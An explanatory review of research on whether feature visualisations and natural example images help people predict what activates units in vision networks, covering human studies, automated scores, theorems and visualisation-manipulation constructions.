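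Networks that classify ImageNet more accurately tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5. Many of the 835 networks are variants of the same designs, so their scores are not all independent evidence. But the survey is large enough that newer networks are unlikely to have a large advantage that the nine-network study missed.

Scores also depended on a unit's place in the network. They started high, fell over the first fifth of the layers, rose steadily and dropped again in the last tenth. Convolutional layers scored slightly higher than normalisation layers, and wider layers tended to score higher than narrow ones. This last result fits the idea that units share features when a layer has too few units, though width often changes with depth.

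To see how scores change during training, the researchers trained a ResNet-50 for 100 passes through ImageNet. The average score rose to about 0.93 after the first pass, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network first learns simple detectors, such as ones for colours, and later replaces them with more complex ones that people find harder to recognise.

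Even before training, when the network's weights were random, the average score was above the 0.5 expected from guessing. The network's units responded strongly to certain colours, so their extreme photographs looked alike, which made the right choice easier.

### What a similarity score leaves out

The automated rater receives only images. Its calculation includes no hypothesis about what activates the unit and no step that separates a cause from something that usually accompanies it. Yet it predicts which units people find easy almost as well as the noise in the data allows. This suggests that success in the human task depends largely on visual similarity, as Borowski and colleagues had acknowledged. The correlation doesn't prove that people do the task the same way, since someone who forms a theory about the unit may also do best when the images look alike. But the rater's success does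 confirm that a good score on this task doesn't require understanding what causes the unit to activate.

Any fault in the human task therefore carries over to the automated score. Both depend on the extremes of a unit's activation, and both can be solved by recognising the weakly activating image. A control that Colin and colleagues later ran reverses one of the rankings. The close agreement between the program and people can't reveal faults they share, because the researchers judged the program against people's answers.

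Zimmermann and colleagues see a further risk if developers begin to train networks for a high score. Such a network might score well while its workings remained obscure, and people might trust it too much. The untrained network shows how this could happen, since units that only sort photographs by colour can raise the score but reveal little about how the network recognises a dog.

*AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, May 2026) proposes a measure that could expose part of this problem. Its first test uses an odd-one-out task, again with DreamSim or LPIPS in place of people, to assess how consistent a unit's most activating inputs look. The second compares several units to estimate how many distinct concepts they cover together. A network full of near-identical colour detectors might do well on the first test but should do badly on the second. The published abstract gives no results, and both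 tests still depend on visual similarity.

### Scoring feature visualisations automatically

Nearly all of this work used photographs as references. Zimmermann and colleagues checked the automated score once with feature visualisations, keeping every setting the same, and found a correlation of 0.95 between the automated and human scores of whole networks. They do not report a correlation for single units, where the choice of similarity measure had mattered most. The check therefore supports using the score to rank networks by how readable their feature visualisations are, but not to identify which units have visualisations that work well.

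The program would be even less suitable for deciding whether feature visualisations or photographs are the better explanation. Photographs resemble each other in lighting, colour and composition, and synthetic images share little of this. The program subtracts the similarity to one set of synthetic images from the similarity to another, which cancels some of the mismatch. But the remaining differences may be smaller for reasons unrelated to the unit, and a constant chosen to fit people's answers with photographs would turn them into lower scores. People can also learn over a few trials that a swirl of fur and eyes stands for a dog, while the way DreamSim computes similarity stays fixed. Anyone using the program for this comparison would first need to show that it also predicts people's accuracy unit by unit with synthetic references.

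General-purpose AI models could also act as raters. In a pilot study, *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) had four people and two models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-flash-lite, describe what sets of four synthetic images had in common and rate each set's clarity from 1 to 4. The sets covered 100 feature directions, and the raters didn't know which method had made the images. The people and both models rated the study's own method highest, ahead of MACO and one other method. Agreement on the best of three methods is weak evidence that the models could replace people in rating individual features. The study also didn't ask the people or the models to predict how the network would respond to images.

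## Tests on the network itself

The human studies don't show whether people misread feature visualisations or the images reveal little about how a unit responds to photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on the human studies, tested the second possibility without participants. They built networks with misleading visualisations, measured how an ordinary network processes visualisations and photographs, and proved theorems about how much can be learned about a function from its extremes.

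### A unit with a false visualisation

Geirhos and colleagues show how to build a unit that responds to photographs of feathers but has a doughnut as its visualisation. Let $F$ be the activation of an existing unit that responds to feathers and $D$ that of one that responds to doughnuts. A small added classifier outputs $E = 1$ for a photograph and $E = 0$ for an image from any stage of the visualisation process. Three more units combine these numbers:

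$$B = \max(0,\, D - kE), \qquad C = \max(0,\, F + kE - k), \qquad A = B + C.$$

The constant $k$ is at least as large as any activation of the two original units, say 100. For a photograph of feathers with $F = 12$ and $D = 3$, $B$ is zero because 3 − 100 is negative, and $C$ is 12. The new unit $A$ therefore gives 12, the same as the feather unit. During visualisation $E$ is 0, so $C$ is zero and $A$ equals $D$. As a result, the algorithm increases the activation of the doughnut unit and produces an image of a doughnut.

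The classifier can easily distinguish visualisations from photographs, because the optimisation starts from noise and never produces images that look like photographs. A network with six convolutional layers did this with 99.5% accuracy. Using copies of this circuit, the researchers gave every unit in InceptionV1's final layer the visualisation of a different unit. In another version, they made a unit's visualisation show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

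Their other method needs no classifier. It works because synthetic images usually activate a unit far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added filters to a layer of ResNet-50 that output zero unless the activation exceeds the highest level that any photograph produces. The optimisation soon exceeds that level, and the added filters then determine what the image looks like. All 512 channels in the layer ended up with nearly the same visualisation, and the network's accuracy didn't change. In a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples, some photographs activated units more strongly than the visualisations did, so the researchers had to lower the threshold, which reduced accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

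These constructions prove that a unit's responses to photographs don't determine its visualisation. Activation maximisation searches among images unlike any in the training set, and a network can respond to such images in almost any way without losing accuracy. The constructions don't show that ordinary training produces units with misleading visualisations. Geirhos and colleagues present the constructions as a proof of concept and say that deliberate deception of this kind may rarely be plausible.

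### Manipulation by retraining

Anyone who inspects the network's architecture can find the added parts. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, avoided this by retraining the existing weights to steer the visualisation towards a chosen picture while keeping the responses to real photographs nearly the same. In small networks the visualisation was almost a copy of the chosen picture. In ResNet-50 it showed parts of the picture, such as a Dalmatian's eyes and fur, but not the whole composition. Preliminary tests suggest that the manipulation also works against MACO.

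After the manipulation, natural examples still mostly showed what the unit really responded to. Bareeva and colleagues compared the top 100 photographs before and after the manipulation in two networks. From the overlap they report, about 91 of the 100 were the same in one network and 72 in the other, though in the second network a Dalmatian ranked first for a spider unit. Someone who sees spiders in the photographs and a Dalmatian in the synthetic image has good reason to distrust the visualisation. It is therefore useful to look at both kinds of image, even though doing so did not improve people's predictions in the covering test.

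Photographs that strongly activate a unit can mislead too. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) manipulated networks to change how people would interpret strongly activating inputs. According to Geirhos and colleagues, this attack changes a unit's natural examples but not its feature visualisation. *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits* (2024) describes an attack that changes both at once, so agreement between the two does not rule out manipulation. It also describes an attack on circuits, the groups of connected units that researchers identify partly from visualisations.

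### Whether visualisations and photographs activate the same units

Nobody has tampered with most networks, so it matters more whether visualisations are misleading in ordinary ones. Geirhos and colleagues tested this on the output units of an unaltered InceptionV1, because each output unit has a known category. If the visualisation for "cat" shows what makes the network recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do.

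For each layer, the researchers listed all the activations that an image produced and calculated the rank correlation between the lists for two images. They did this for pairs of photographs from the same category ($\rho_{\text{same}}$), for pairs from different categories ($\rho_{\text{diff}}$), and for visualisations paired with photographs of their own category ($\rho_{\text{vis}}$). They then rescaled the result:

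$$S = \frac{\rho_{\text{vis}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}{\rho_{\text{same}} - \rho_{\text{diff}}}.$$

A score of 1 means that, in a given layer, the visualisation of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another. A score of 0 means that it resembles them no more than a photograph of a pizza does. If photographs of cats had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, 0.20 with photographs of pizzas and 0.25 with the visualisation, the score would be 0.25.

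The test covered ten randomly chosen categories, with ten visualisations for each, and InceptionV1's 138 layers and sub-layers. The researchers excluded photographs that the network misclassified and compared only a sample of the remaining pairs, because they estimated that comparing them all would take about 1,800 years.

The score stayed near 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues show the values for individual layers only in charts, but they found the same pattern with two other measures of similarity. They conclude that these visualisations don't explain how the network processes natural images, and suggest this as a possible reason why people predict better from photographs.

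The result is least informative in the earliest layers, which respond to edges and colours. Two photographs of cats may be hardly more alike there than a cat and a pizza, so the denominator of the score is small and the score is noisy. The researchers left out a few layers where the difference was below 0.01, and smoothed the curve. The low scores in the middle of the network are stronger evidence against visualisations, because units there respond to textures and parts of objects, which visualisations are supposed to show.

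Position may account for some of the mismatch. The calculation uses a separate value for every channel at every position, which makes 802,816 values in the largest layer. Photographs usually show one cat, often near the centre, while a synthetic image may scatter eyes and fur across the picture. The synthetic image could therefore get a low score if it activates the same channels as the photographs but in different places. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing the images, as the human studies did when they measured activation, would show how much position matters.

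Proponents would also expect some mismatch, because an image that isolates what makes a cat a cat should leave out the sofa the cat is sitting on, and so should not activate the units that respond to sofas. But the activations it produces should still be more similar to those for photographs of cats than the activations for a photograph of a pizza are, and through much of the network they were not.

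A reviewer asked whether the visualisations scored badly only because they were unlike the images the network was trained on. Geirhos and colleagues recalculated the same-category and different-category baselines with two other collections of photographs, one of which contains no ImageNet categories. Photographs of the same category in these collections still resembled each other far more than visualisations resembled ImageNet photographs, except in the last few layers. This shows that the network processes unfamiliar photographs consistently with one another. The test did not compare unfamiliar kinds of pictures, such as pencil drawings of cats, with ordinary photographs of the same category, which would be a fairer comparison for a synthetic image.

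Passing the test would not prove a visualisation right either. The researchers give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic visualisation of a cow on grass would pass, although the cow is irrelevant to the unit. Natural examples have the same weakness, and they pass almost by definition because they are photographs. So the test can't show whether visualisations separate what activates a unit from what merely appears alongside it. It also covered only the output units of one network and the 2017 method of Olah and colleagues, whereas most of the human studies concerned units inside the network. The link to people's scores is plausible, but Geirhos and colleagues did not check whether people do better on units whose visualisations pass.

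### What the extremes leave undetermined

Better algorithms might produce visualisations that pass this test, but the theorems in *Don't trust your eyes* concern a limit that would remain even with a perfect algorithm. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that turns any image, with pixel values from 0 to 1, into an activation from 0 to 1. An observer learns which image gives the highest activation, which gives the lowest, and what those two activations are, and then has to predict $f(x)$ for any other image $x$.

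One prediction is always available, which is to guess halfway between the two extremes. It can never be wrong by more than half the range. The main theorem states that no method of prediction can guarantee anything better, unless the observer knows more about the function. For every function $f$ and every method of prediction, there is a function $f'$ with the same extremes as $f$ for which the prediction $g$ satisfies

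$$\max_x \big|f'(x) - g(x)\big| \;\ge\; \frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}.$$

This remains true if the observer knows that $f$ is a neural network, that it was trained, that it consists of linear pieces, or that it only rises or only falls.

A small example shows why. Suppose that two units respond to fur, and that $x$ is the share of the picture that fur covers. Their activations are

$$f_1(x) = \max(0,\, 2x - 1), \qquad f_2(x) = \min(1,\, 2x).$$

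| Share of fur | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $f_2$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A picture full of fur gives both units their maximum of 1, and a picture without fur gives both their minimum of 0, so the two units can have identical visualisations. But a photograph half covered in fur doesn't activate the first unit at all and activates the second one fully. Whatever an observer predicts for that photograph will be wrong by at least 0.5 for one of the two. (The flat stretches mean that other pictures reach the same extremes, but giving them a very slight slope would remove these ties and hardly change the example.)

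The extremes always determine the whole function only if it is constant or is a straight line in a single input. Even a linear function of two inputs can be impossible to recover from its extremes, and a colour image for InceptionV1 has 150,528 inputs. If the observer knows that the activation can change only slowly from one image to the next, they may be able to tell from the extremes whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. If the function is convex, meaning that it never bends downwards, the largest possible error in predicting an activation might fall from half the range to a quarter, but no further.

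The theorems concern the worst possible image. In the example, an observer who draws a straight line between the extremes predicts $x$ itself. Whichever unit it is, this prediction is wrong by at most 0.5 and by 0.25 on average. Always guessing 0.5 has the same worst error but an average error of 0.375. The theorems therefore rule out a guarantee, but they do not rule out predictions that are useful for most photographs.

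The theorems also apply to natural examples. Geirhos and colleagues point out that two functions can share their top five or ten images and behave quite differently on other images. They may help explain why a unit is hard to understand from any set of extreme images, but the theorems can't explain why people do better with photographs than with synthetic images.

### Why people can still do better than chance

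Geirhos and colleagues see no conflict between the theorems and the high scores in the image-choice task of Borowski and colleagues, since an observer's way of guessing can happen to suit a particular unit. The choice of query images also helps explain the scores. In the fur example, someone choosing between a photograph with 95% fur and one with 5% will be right for both units. The units differ most in the middle of the range, which that task did not test. When Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel later used less extreme photographs, accuracy fell sharply, as one would expect if the reference images give little information about the middle of the range.

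How often people's guesses match real units depends on the kinds of functions that training tends to produce. Geirhos and colleagues argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that a network could easily learn, but they say they don't know how likely training is to produce them. They leave this as an open problem because solving it would require a much better theory of what networks learn from real data.

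The researchers tested one prediction of the theory, that people should find simpler units easier to understand. For 84 units of InceptionV1, they started from photographs that strongly activated the unit, optimised them further, and measured how sharply the direction of steepest increase in activation turned from step to step. People had done better on units where this direction turned less at the start (a rank correlation of −0.36, p = 0.001). The correlation weakened when the researchers included later steps. Another measure of simplicity, based on how far the optimisation strayed from a straight line, had almost no correlation with people's scores (0.02, p = 0.86). Because the researchers tried several versions of the measure, the one positive result needs to be repeated on other units. They call the evidence very preliminary.

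### Testing a visualisation's suggestion

Researchers who use feature visualisation seldom rely on the images alone. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gives seven arguments that certain units of InceptionV1 detect curves, and only one is a visualisation. The paper claims that the visualisation establishes a causal link because the algorithm added everything in the image to raise the activation. That inference is too quick, because a single image can include things the unit doesn't need, such as the eyes in an image for the dog-fur unit discussed by Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert.

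The other arguments are more convincing, because they rest on tests that the visualisation could have failed. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) report many of these tests in *Curve Detectors*. They studied ten units in mixed3b that each seem to respond to curves at a particular angle. The visualisations always showed curves, even with a diversity term. But the researchers acknowledged that a unit might behave quite differently at lower activations, so they looked at the whole range of activations.

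Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, sampled from every level of unit 379's activation, without seeing their activations. He labelled each one as a curve, an imperfect curve, a curve facing another way or something unrelated. Nearly all the images that activated the unit strongly showed curves in the right orientation. Weak activations were far more common, and many came from images in which he saw no curve. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total activation, weighted by how often each level of activation occurs.

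Cammarata and colleagues attribute the remaining 45% to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the unit by mistake. To look for curves the labeller had missed, they visualised the activity in the previous layer that contributed to the unit's response, and often found faint curves. This is weaker evidence than the blind labelling, because the pictures are themselves feature visualisations, made from a layer that already contains simpler curve detectors.

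The researchers then rotated photographs that activated one of the units. As they did so, that unit's activation gradually fell and the activation of the unit for the next angle rose. They also drew curves, varying the angle and the radius separately. Some of these drawings raised the unit's activation to 24 standard deviations above its average for photographs. The strongest responses came from drawings whose angle and curvature were close to those in the unit's visualisation, so the visualisation had correctly shown which curves activate the unit most. Other drawings indicated that the curve's colour mattered little.

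They also drew corners made of two straight lines, to test whether any shape at the right orientation would activate the units. The units responded when one line followed the direction of their preferred curve, and more strongly when the whole corner resembled that curve. Rounding the corner raised the activation further. Unlike placing a large square over a photograph, this kind of test can distinguish a curve from a straight line or a corner.

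Drawings like these also supply information that a visualisation leaves out. *Zoom In* and *Curve Detectors* both treat the range of images that a unit responds to as part of what needs explaining. *Diverse feature visualizations* (2018) had already argued that the strongest stimulus gives a very incomplete picture of a unit, and that researchers also need to know which changes leave its response the same. For the curve detectors, these include changes in colour, brightness and, within wide limits, radius.

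But the drawings also showed that barely visible changes in angle or curvature could shift the activation by several standard deviations. Even someone who knows exactly what such a unit responds to could not predict the effect of every small change. This may limit how well people can do in any test of causal understanding, whatever explanation they receive.

The most demanding test was to rebuild the units. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) worked out from the network's weights how earlier units combine to detect a curve, then set the weights of a small artificial network by hand on the same principles. Its units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, across a range of angles and radii. Weights based on a mistaken idea of what the units detect, such as clocks, would be unlikely to reproduce these responses.

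### What the visualisations contributed

Many of the photographs that most strongly activate unit 379 show clocks, so a person who saw only those photographs might well conclude that the unit detects clocks. The visualisation shows a curve with no clock around it, and tests with drawn curves later confirmed that a curve is enough to activate the unit. The visualisation therefore separated a cause from something that often accompanies it, as proponents of the method promise. A person could also have avoided the mistake by looking at photographs that activate the unit less strongly, which show many other curved things.

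Curve detectors suit this approach unusually well. Cammarata and colleagues chose them partly because they lie only a few layers into the network and because curves are easy to draw. A unit that responds to dogs' heads from any direction needs more elaborate stimuli, and Olah and colleagues suggest making them with a three-dimensional model. A single kind of stimulus would not be enough to test a polysemantic unit.

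Also, a visualisation of one unit can suggest only what that unit responds to. Cammarata and colleagues found that units responding to two curves at once partly filled the gaps between the angles that the ten curve detectors covered. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) found additional curve detectors in these gaps with an algorithm that looks for combinations of units. Studying the units one at a time had not revealed these detectors.

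Supporters and critics both accept feature visualisation as a source of hypotheses. Geirhos and colleagues recommend it for exploration but not for confirmation, and always alongside other methods, including natural examples. The two sides disagree about how far people can trust a first impression. Cammarata and colleagues spent months on ten units but write that they had understood the basics at first glance, and that this is usually possible for other families of units too. The human studies suggest that first impressions are less reliable for units drawn at random, since visualisations helped people only a little in the covering test of Zimmermann and colleagues. Experienced researchers may form better hypotheses than those participants did, but the work on curve detectors doesn't report how many first impressions later tests overturned, or how many of the correct ones photographs would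 have suggested just as well.

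## Asking people to point and describe instead of choose

In the image-choice task, people can find the right photograph by ruling out the wrong one. Colin and colleagues measured how often this works, and argue that the task is therefore unsuitable for comparing networks. This control also weakens some of the earlier results. The researchers designed two tasks that give participants nothing to rule out. In one, people click on the part of a new photograph where they expect a feature to appear. In the other, they describe the feature in their own words. These tasks can't show how much feature visualisations help, because every participant saw the visualisations together with photographs.

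### Ruling out the wrong photograph

Suppose the weakly activating references for a unit all show corn, and one of the two query photographs also shows corn. A participant can then correctly choose the other photograph without knowing what the strongly activating references have in common. Colin and colleagues give a real trial of this kind, in which it is easy to rule out corn but hard to say what the unit detects.

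Borowski and colleagues had varied the reference images in Experiment II because participants mentioned this shortcut, but nobody had measured how well people could do by elimination alone.

Colin and colleagues did so with two of the networks from the 2023 comparison, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. They kept the weakly activating references and replaced the strongly activating ones with photographs from the middle of the unit's ranking, around 25,000th of 50,000. These photographs reveal little or nothing about what activates the unit, so people should have scored 50% if the task measured only whether they understood what activates it.

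| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants in the control | 62 | 46 |
| Answers | 2,480 | 1,840 |
| Score in the control | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| 95% interval | 58.1–62.0% | 51.3–55.9% |
| Original score with natural examples | 83% | 80% |

Both control scores are significantly above 50%. The published intervals treat every answer as independent, but many answers are about the same units, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. Even so, elimination evidently works better for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32.

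Part of the 60% might come from the query photographs themselves, since the researchers didn't test these two networks without references. In the original experiment on InceptionV1, people without references scored close to 50%, so elimination is the more likely explanation. Knowing what a unit does not respond to is knowledge about the unit, but it isn't what researchers usually mean when they report that people understand what activates it.

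### Whether the ranking reverses

Zimmermann and colleagues had found a slightly higher score for ResNet-50 than for ViT-B/32. Colin and colleagues subtract each network's control score from its original score:

$$83 - 60.0 = 23.0, \qquad 80 - 53.6 = 26.4.$$

(The paper gives the second figure as 27.) They conclude that the ranking reverses, with the vision transformer ahead.

Subtraction puts the network with the higher control score at a disadvantage, because no score can exceed 100%. ResNet-50 could gain at most 40 points over its control, and ViT-B/32 could gain 46.4. A simple model takes this into account. Suppose people understand the strongly activating references in a share $k$ of trials and always get those right. In the remaining trials, they do as well as people in the control, who score $b$. Their overall score $S$ is then

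$$S = k + (1-k)\,b, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{S-b}{1-b}.$$

This gives 57.5% for ResNet-50 and 56.9% for ViT-B/32, so the reversal disappears and the two networks come out practically equal.

The reversal is also well within the margin of error. With 84 units per network, the difference between two original scores is uncertain by about 4.5 points either way, and the difference between the two control scores by about 3, so the transformer's 3.4-point lead is uncertain by about 5.4. The control therefore removes the already weak grounds for ranking ResNet-50 above ViT-B/32, but it does not establish the opposite ranking.

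### Which earlier results the control affects

Elimination affects comparisons between networks most. Suppose people score 80% on two networks, but elimination alone would give 50% on one and 60% on the other. By the formula above, people understood the references in 60% of trials for the first network and 50% for the second, a ten-point difference that the equal scores would hide. Nobody has measured elimination for the other seven networks in the 2023 comparison, so its finding that larger networks are no easier to understand is less certain than it seemed.

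The automated survey of 835 networks has the same weakness, because the machine interpretability score also uses similarity to the weakly activating references. The researchers could address this with little effort by running the program again with moderately activating photographs in place of the strongly activating ones and comparing the two scores for every unit.

Elimination may also explain part of the sharp fall in accuracy when Zimmermann and colleagues made both query photographs less extreme. The weakly activating photograph became harder to recognise, so some people may have done worse because they could no longer rule it out, rather than because they had reached the limit of their understanding.

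The consequences are less clear for comparisons of reference types within one network. Colin and colleagues ran their control only with photographs. In the synthetic condition of the original task, the weakly activating references were also synthetic, which may have made them harder to match to a photograph. If so, elimination was easier with natural examples, and part of their advantage did not come from showing more clearly what activates a unit.

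Elimination is unlikely to account for all of the advantage of natural examples. If elimination were impossible with synthetic references, the score of 82% in Experiment I would imply that people understood those references in 64% of trials. If they understood natural examples no more often, they would need to score about 78% by elimination alone to reach the observed 92%. That is far above the 60% for ResNet-50, though nobody has run the control on InceptionV1. People also did better with natural examples in the parts of Experiment II that had no weakly activating references. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that natural examples help more than synthetic ones, but not how much more.

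Feature visualisations probably help less, compared with no explanation, than the rise from about 50% to 82% in Experiment I suggests. The no-reference condition removed both sets of references, so the rise includes whatever people learned from the weakly activating images. In Experiment II, people scored 64% with a single strongly activating synthetic image, which suggests a smaller benefit, though they saw only one such image instead of nine.

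The occlusion task of Zimmermann and colleagues differs because it has no weakly activating references. People can still succeed at it without understanding the unit, but the 60% score without references already reflects such shortcuts. The control therefore does not affect the seven-point gain from feature visualisations.

### Clicking on a feature

Colin and colleagues studied the last layer of six vision transformers. Two are supervised networks, trained on photographs with category labels. The other four are foundation models, general-purpose networks that other systems build on. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from images alone, while CLIP and SigLIP learned from images paired with text. The researchers tested feature directions instead of single units. They found these directions with a sparse autoencoder, an algorithm that splits a layer's activity into many separate features.

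To make the networks comparable, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for all of them, each from a different broad category. For each photograph and network, they picked the three features that contributed most to a classifier's decision about that photograph. This gave 1,677 trials per network. Because some features came up more than once, the number of different features ranged from 545 to 1,305. A pilot had shown that testing more features gave steadier averages than collecting more answers about each one.

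The explanation of a feature has three parts, all on the screen at once:

- a synthetic image made with MACO;
- nine photographs that strongly activate the feature;
- a heatmap for each photograph, which marks where the feature is active.

The participant sees a new photograph and clicks where the feature should be most pronounced. The instructions warn that the feature does not have to involve the main object and that the synthetic image may look bizarre.

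The correct answer comes from another heatmap, which the participants don't see. A method called RISE makes it by covering random parts of the photograph many times and recording how the feature's activation changes. As in the occlusion task, participants have to identify which region matters to the network, but they choose from the whole photograph instead of two squares, so they are much less likely to guess correctly by luck.

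### Turning a click into a score

A raw heatmap value means little by itself, because some features are active in one small spot and others across half the photograph. The researchers first compute the click's rank $p$, the share of pixels whose heatmap value is no higher than the value at the click. They also compute $p_\mu$, the rank that a pixel with the heatmap's average value would have. The score is then

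$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5 - 0.5\cdot\dfrac{p_\mu - p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu,\\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\cdot\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A click on the most active pixel scores 1, and a click on a pixel of average activity scores 0.5.

Suppose a feature responds to a dog's muzzle, and 70% of the pixels lie at or below the heatmap's average, so $p_\mu = 0.70$. If someone clicks near the muzzle, at a point with rank 0.91, the score is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.21/0.30 = 0.85$. If someone else clicks on the lawn, at a point with rank 0.35, the score is $0.5 - 0.5 \times 0.35/0.70 = 0.25$.

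Colin and colleagues call 0.5 the chance level, but a person who clicked at random would usually average something else. Random clicks fall below the average pixel with probability $p_\mu$ and then score 0.25 on average. Otherwise they average 0.75. The expected score is therefore

$$0.25\,p_\mu + 0.75\,(1-p_\mu) = 0.75 - 0.5\,p_\mu,$$

which is 0.40 in the example. It equals 0.5 only when half the pixels lie below the average. For a feature that is active in one small spot, most pixels lie below the average, so random clicking scores less. The formula puts all features on one scale, but it does not give them all the same baseline.

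People who know nothing about a feature would probably click on the main object rather than at random. That should often work, because the researchers chose the features that contributed most to the classification of the photograph. The study has no condition without an explanation, so we don't know how high such people would score. Colin and colleagues found the same gap in the image-choice task. The baseline could again differ between networks, and may well be higher for the supervised ones, whose training rewards them for naming the main object.

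### Describing a feature

In the second task, people see the same explanation, write a short description of the feature, and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers collected about 900 descriptions per network, covering about 300 features spread evenly from the easiest to the hardest in the pointing task.

The researchers scored the descriptions in two ways. *Plausibility* measures how well a description fits the photographs. A program crops each of the nine photographs to a 96 × 96 pixel square around the point where the feature is most active. CLIP, a model that compares text with images, then measures the similarity between the description and each square, and the score is the average of the nine similarities. Scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.35. The baseline, from descriptions paired with photographs for a different feature, averaged 0.19.

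The squares are meant to reward precise descriptions. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same with whole photographs, but the description that mentions the eyes scored slightly higher with the squares. However, each square is 43% as wide as the photograph, slightly wider than the one in the occlusion task. It may contain a dog's whole face, in which case "dog's eyes" and "dog's face" both fit it well.

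*Agreement* measures how similarly different people describe the same feature. A language model turns each description into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between the lists for that feature. Agreement doesn't guarantee that people are right, as the occlusion task showed.

### Scores for six vision transformers

The researchers recruited about 440 people on Prolific and kept the answers of the 377 who passed at least four of six practice trials, passed all four attention checks and finished in a normal time. These rules did not depend on answers in the main trials, but the practice rule may have excluded some people whom the explanations misled. The analysis covers about 13,400 clicks and descriptions.

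*Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*, a related conference paper by Colin and colleagues, reports only the pointing task, with 228 participants. Both papers give the same test statistic for the difference between networks, so they evidently describe the same data and do not count as independent evidence.

| Network | Pointing | Pointing, second heatmap method | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
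|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised, smaller) | 80.3% | 69.2% | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0% | 73.8% | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0% | 64.9% | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6% | 72.4% | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7% | 72.2% | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4% | 57.8% | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, the supervised network the same size as the foundation models, scored better than all four of them on pointing, plausibility and agreement. The pointing and description tasks produced similar rankings, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.84 across the six networks. Colin and colleagues conclude that the two tasks measure the same property of a network, and that future studies might need only one of them.

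The pointing scores depend partly on the method used to make the heatmaps. To check this, the researchers rescored the same clicks with HSIC, another method for finding the regions that matter, and the scores fell by 6 to 14 points. ViT-B still came first, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S dropped below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The paper describes the broad ordering as unchanged, which is fair for DINOv2 and SigLIP, since both remain well behind. For DINOv3 and CLIP, the evidence of a disadvantage is much weaker than it appears from the first column.

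Comparing the two methods also gives some idea of how high a score could go. The researchers scored the most active point in each HSIC heatmap against the RISE heatmap, as if a participant had clicked there. The median scores were between 89% and 95%, depending on the network. No comparable figure exists for the occlusion task. HSIC can test the network directly, so the 86% that people reached on ViT-B is impressive. But without a no-explanation condition, we can't tell how much of that 86% is due to the explanation.

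The plausibility results were more consistent when the researchers replaced CLIP as the scorer with six other models that compare text and images. Among the five networks of equal size, ViT-B came first and SigLIP last every time, even when a SigLIP model did the scoring. The differences are modest, however. ViT-B's descriptions scored 0.083 above the baseline of 0.19, and SigLIP's scored 0.063 above it.

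### Confidence without accuracy

People were about equally confident whichever network's features they described. Average confidence ratings ranged from 3.38 to 3.68, while pointing scores ranged from 71% to 86%. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest scores for pointing and agreement and the second-lowest for plausibility. Confidence had a correlation of only 0.34 with plausibility and 0.30 with agreement.

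DINOv2 may have ranked first by chance. Subtracting the 228 people in the pointing task leaves about 149 for the descriptions, or roughly 25 per network if each person saw only one. Some people tend to give higher ratings than others, which could easily shift the average of such a small group by a tenth or two. It is safer to conclude that people did not notice when the features became harder. Colin and colleagues also show individual features that a participant named confidently but wrongly.

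This agrees with the nine-network comparison, where confident answers based on synthetic images were rarely more accurate than hesitant ones. The finding matters particularly for DINOv2, because other researchers have treated its features as good examples of interpretable features, and even features that look clear to the person studying them need to be tested.

### Why localised features are easier

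Colin and colleagues looked for properties that set the easier networks apart. The best predictor was *locality*, the extent to which a feature's activity concentrates in a small part of the photograph. They calculated it from the heatmaps with the Hoyer measure. For a heatmap $\mathbf{x}$ with $n$ pixels,

$$H(\mathbf{x}) = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1/\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1},$$

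where $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_1$ is the sum of the pixel values and $\lVert\mathbf{x}\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The measure is 0 when all pixels are equally active and 1 when only one is active. In a heatmap of 100 pixels, it is about 0.76 if 10 of them are equally active and the rest are zero, and about 0.33 if 50 are.

Across the six networks, locality correlated with the pointing score (0.91), plausibility (0.99) and agreement (0.82). The researchers' explanation is that a small active region gives people a definite thing to look for, such as a part of an object, while a diffuse one leaves them to guess what several large regions have in common.

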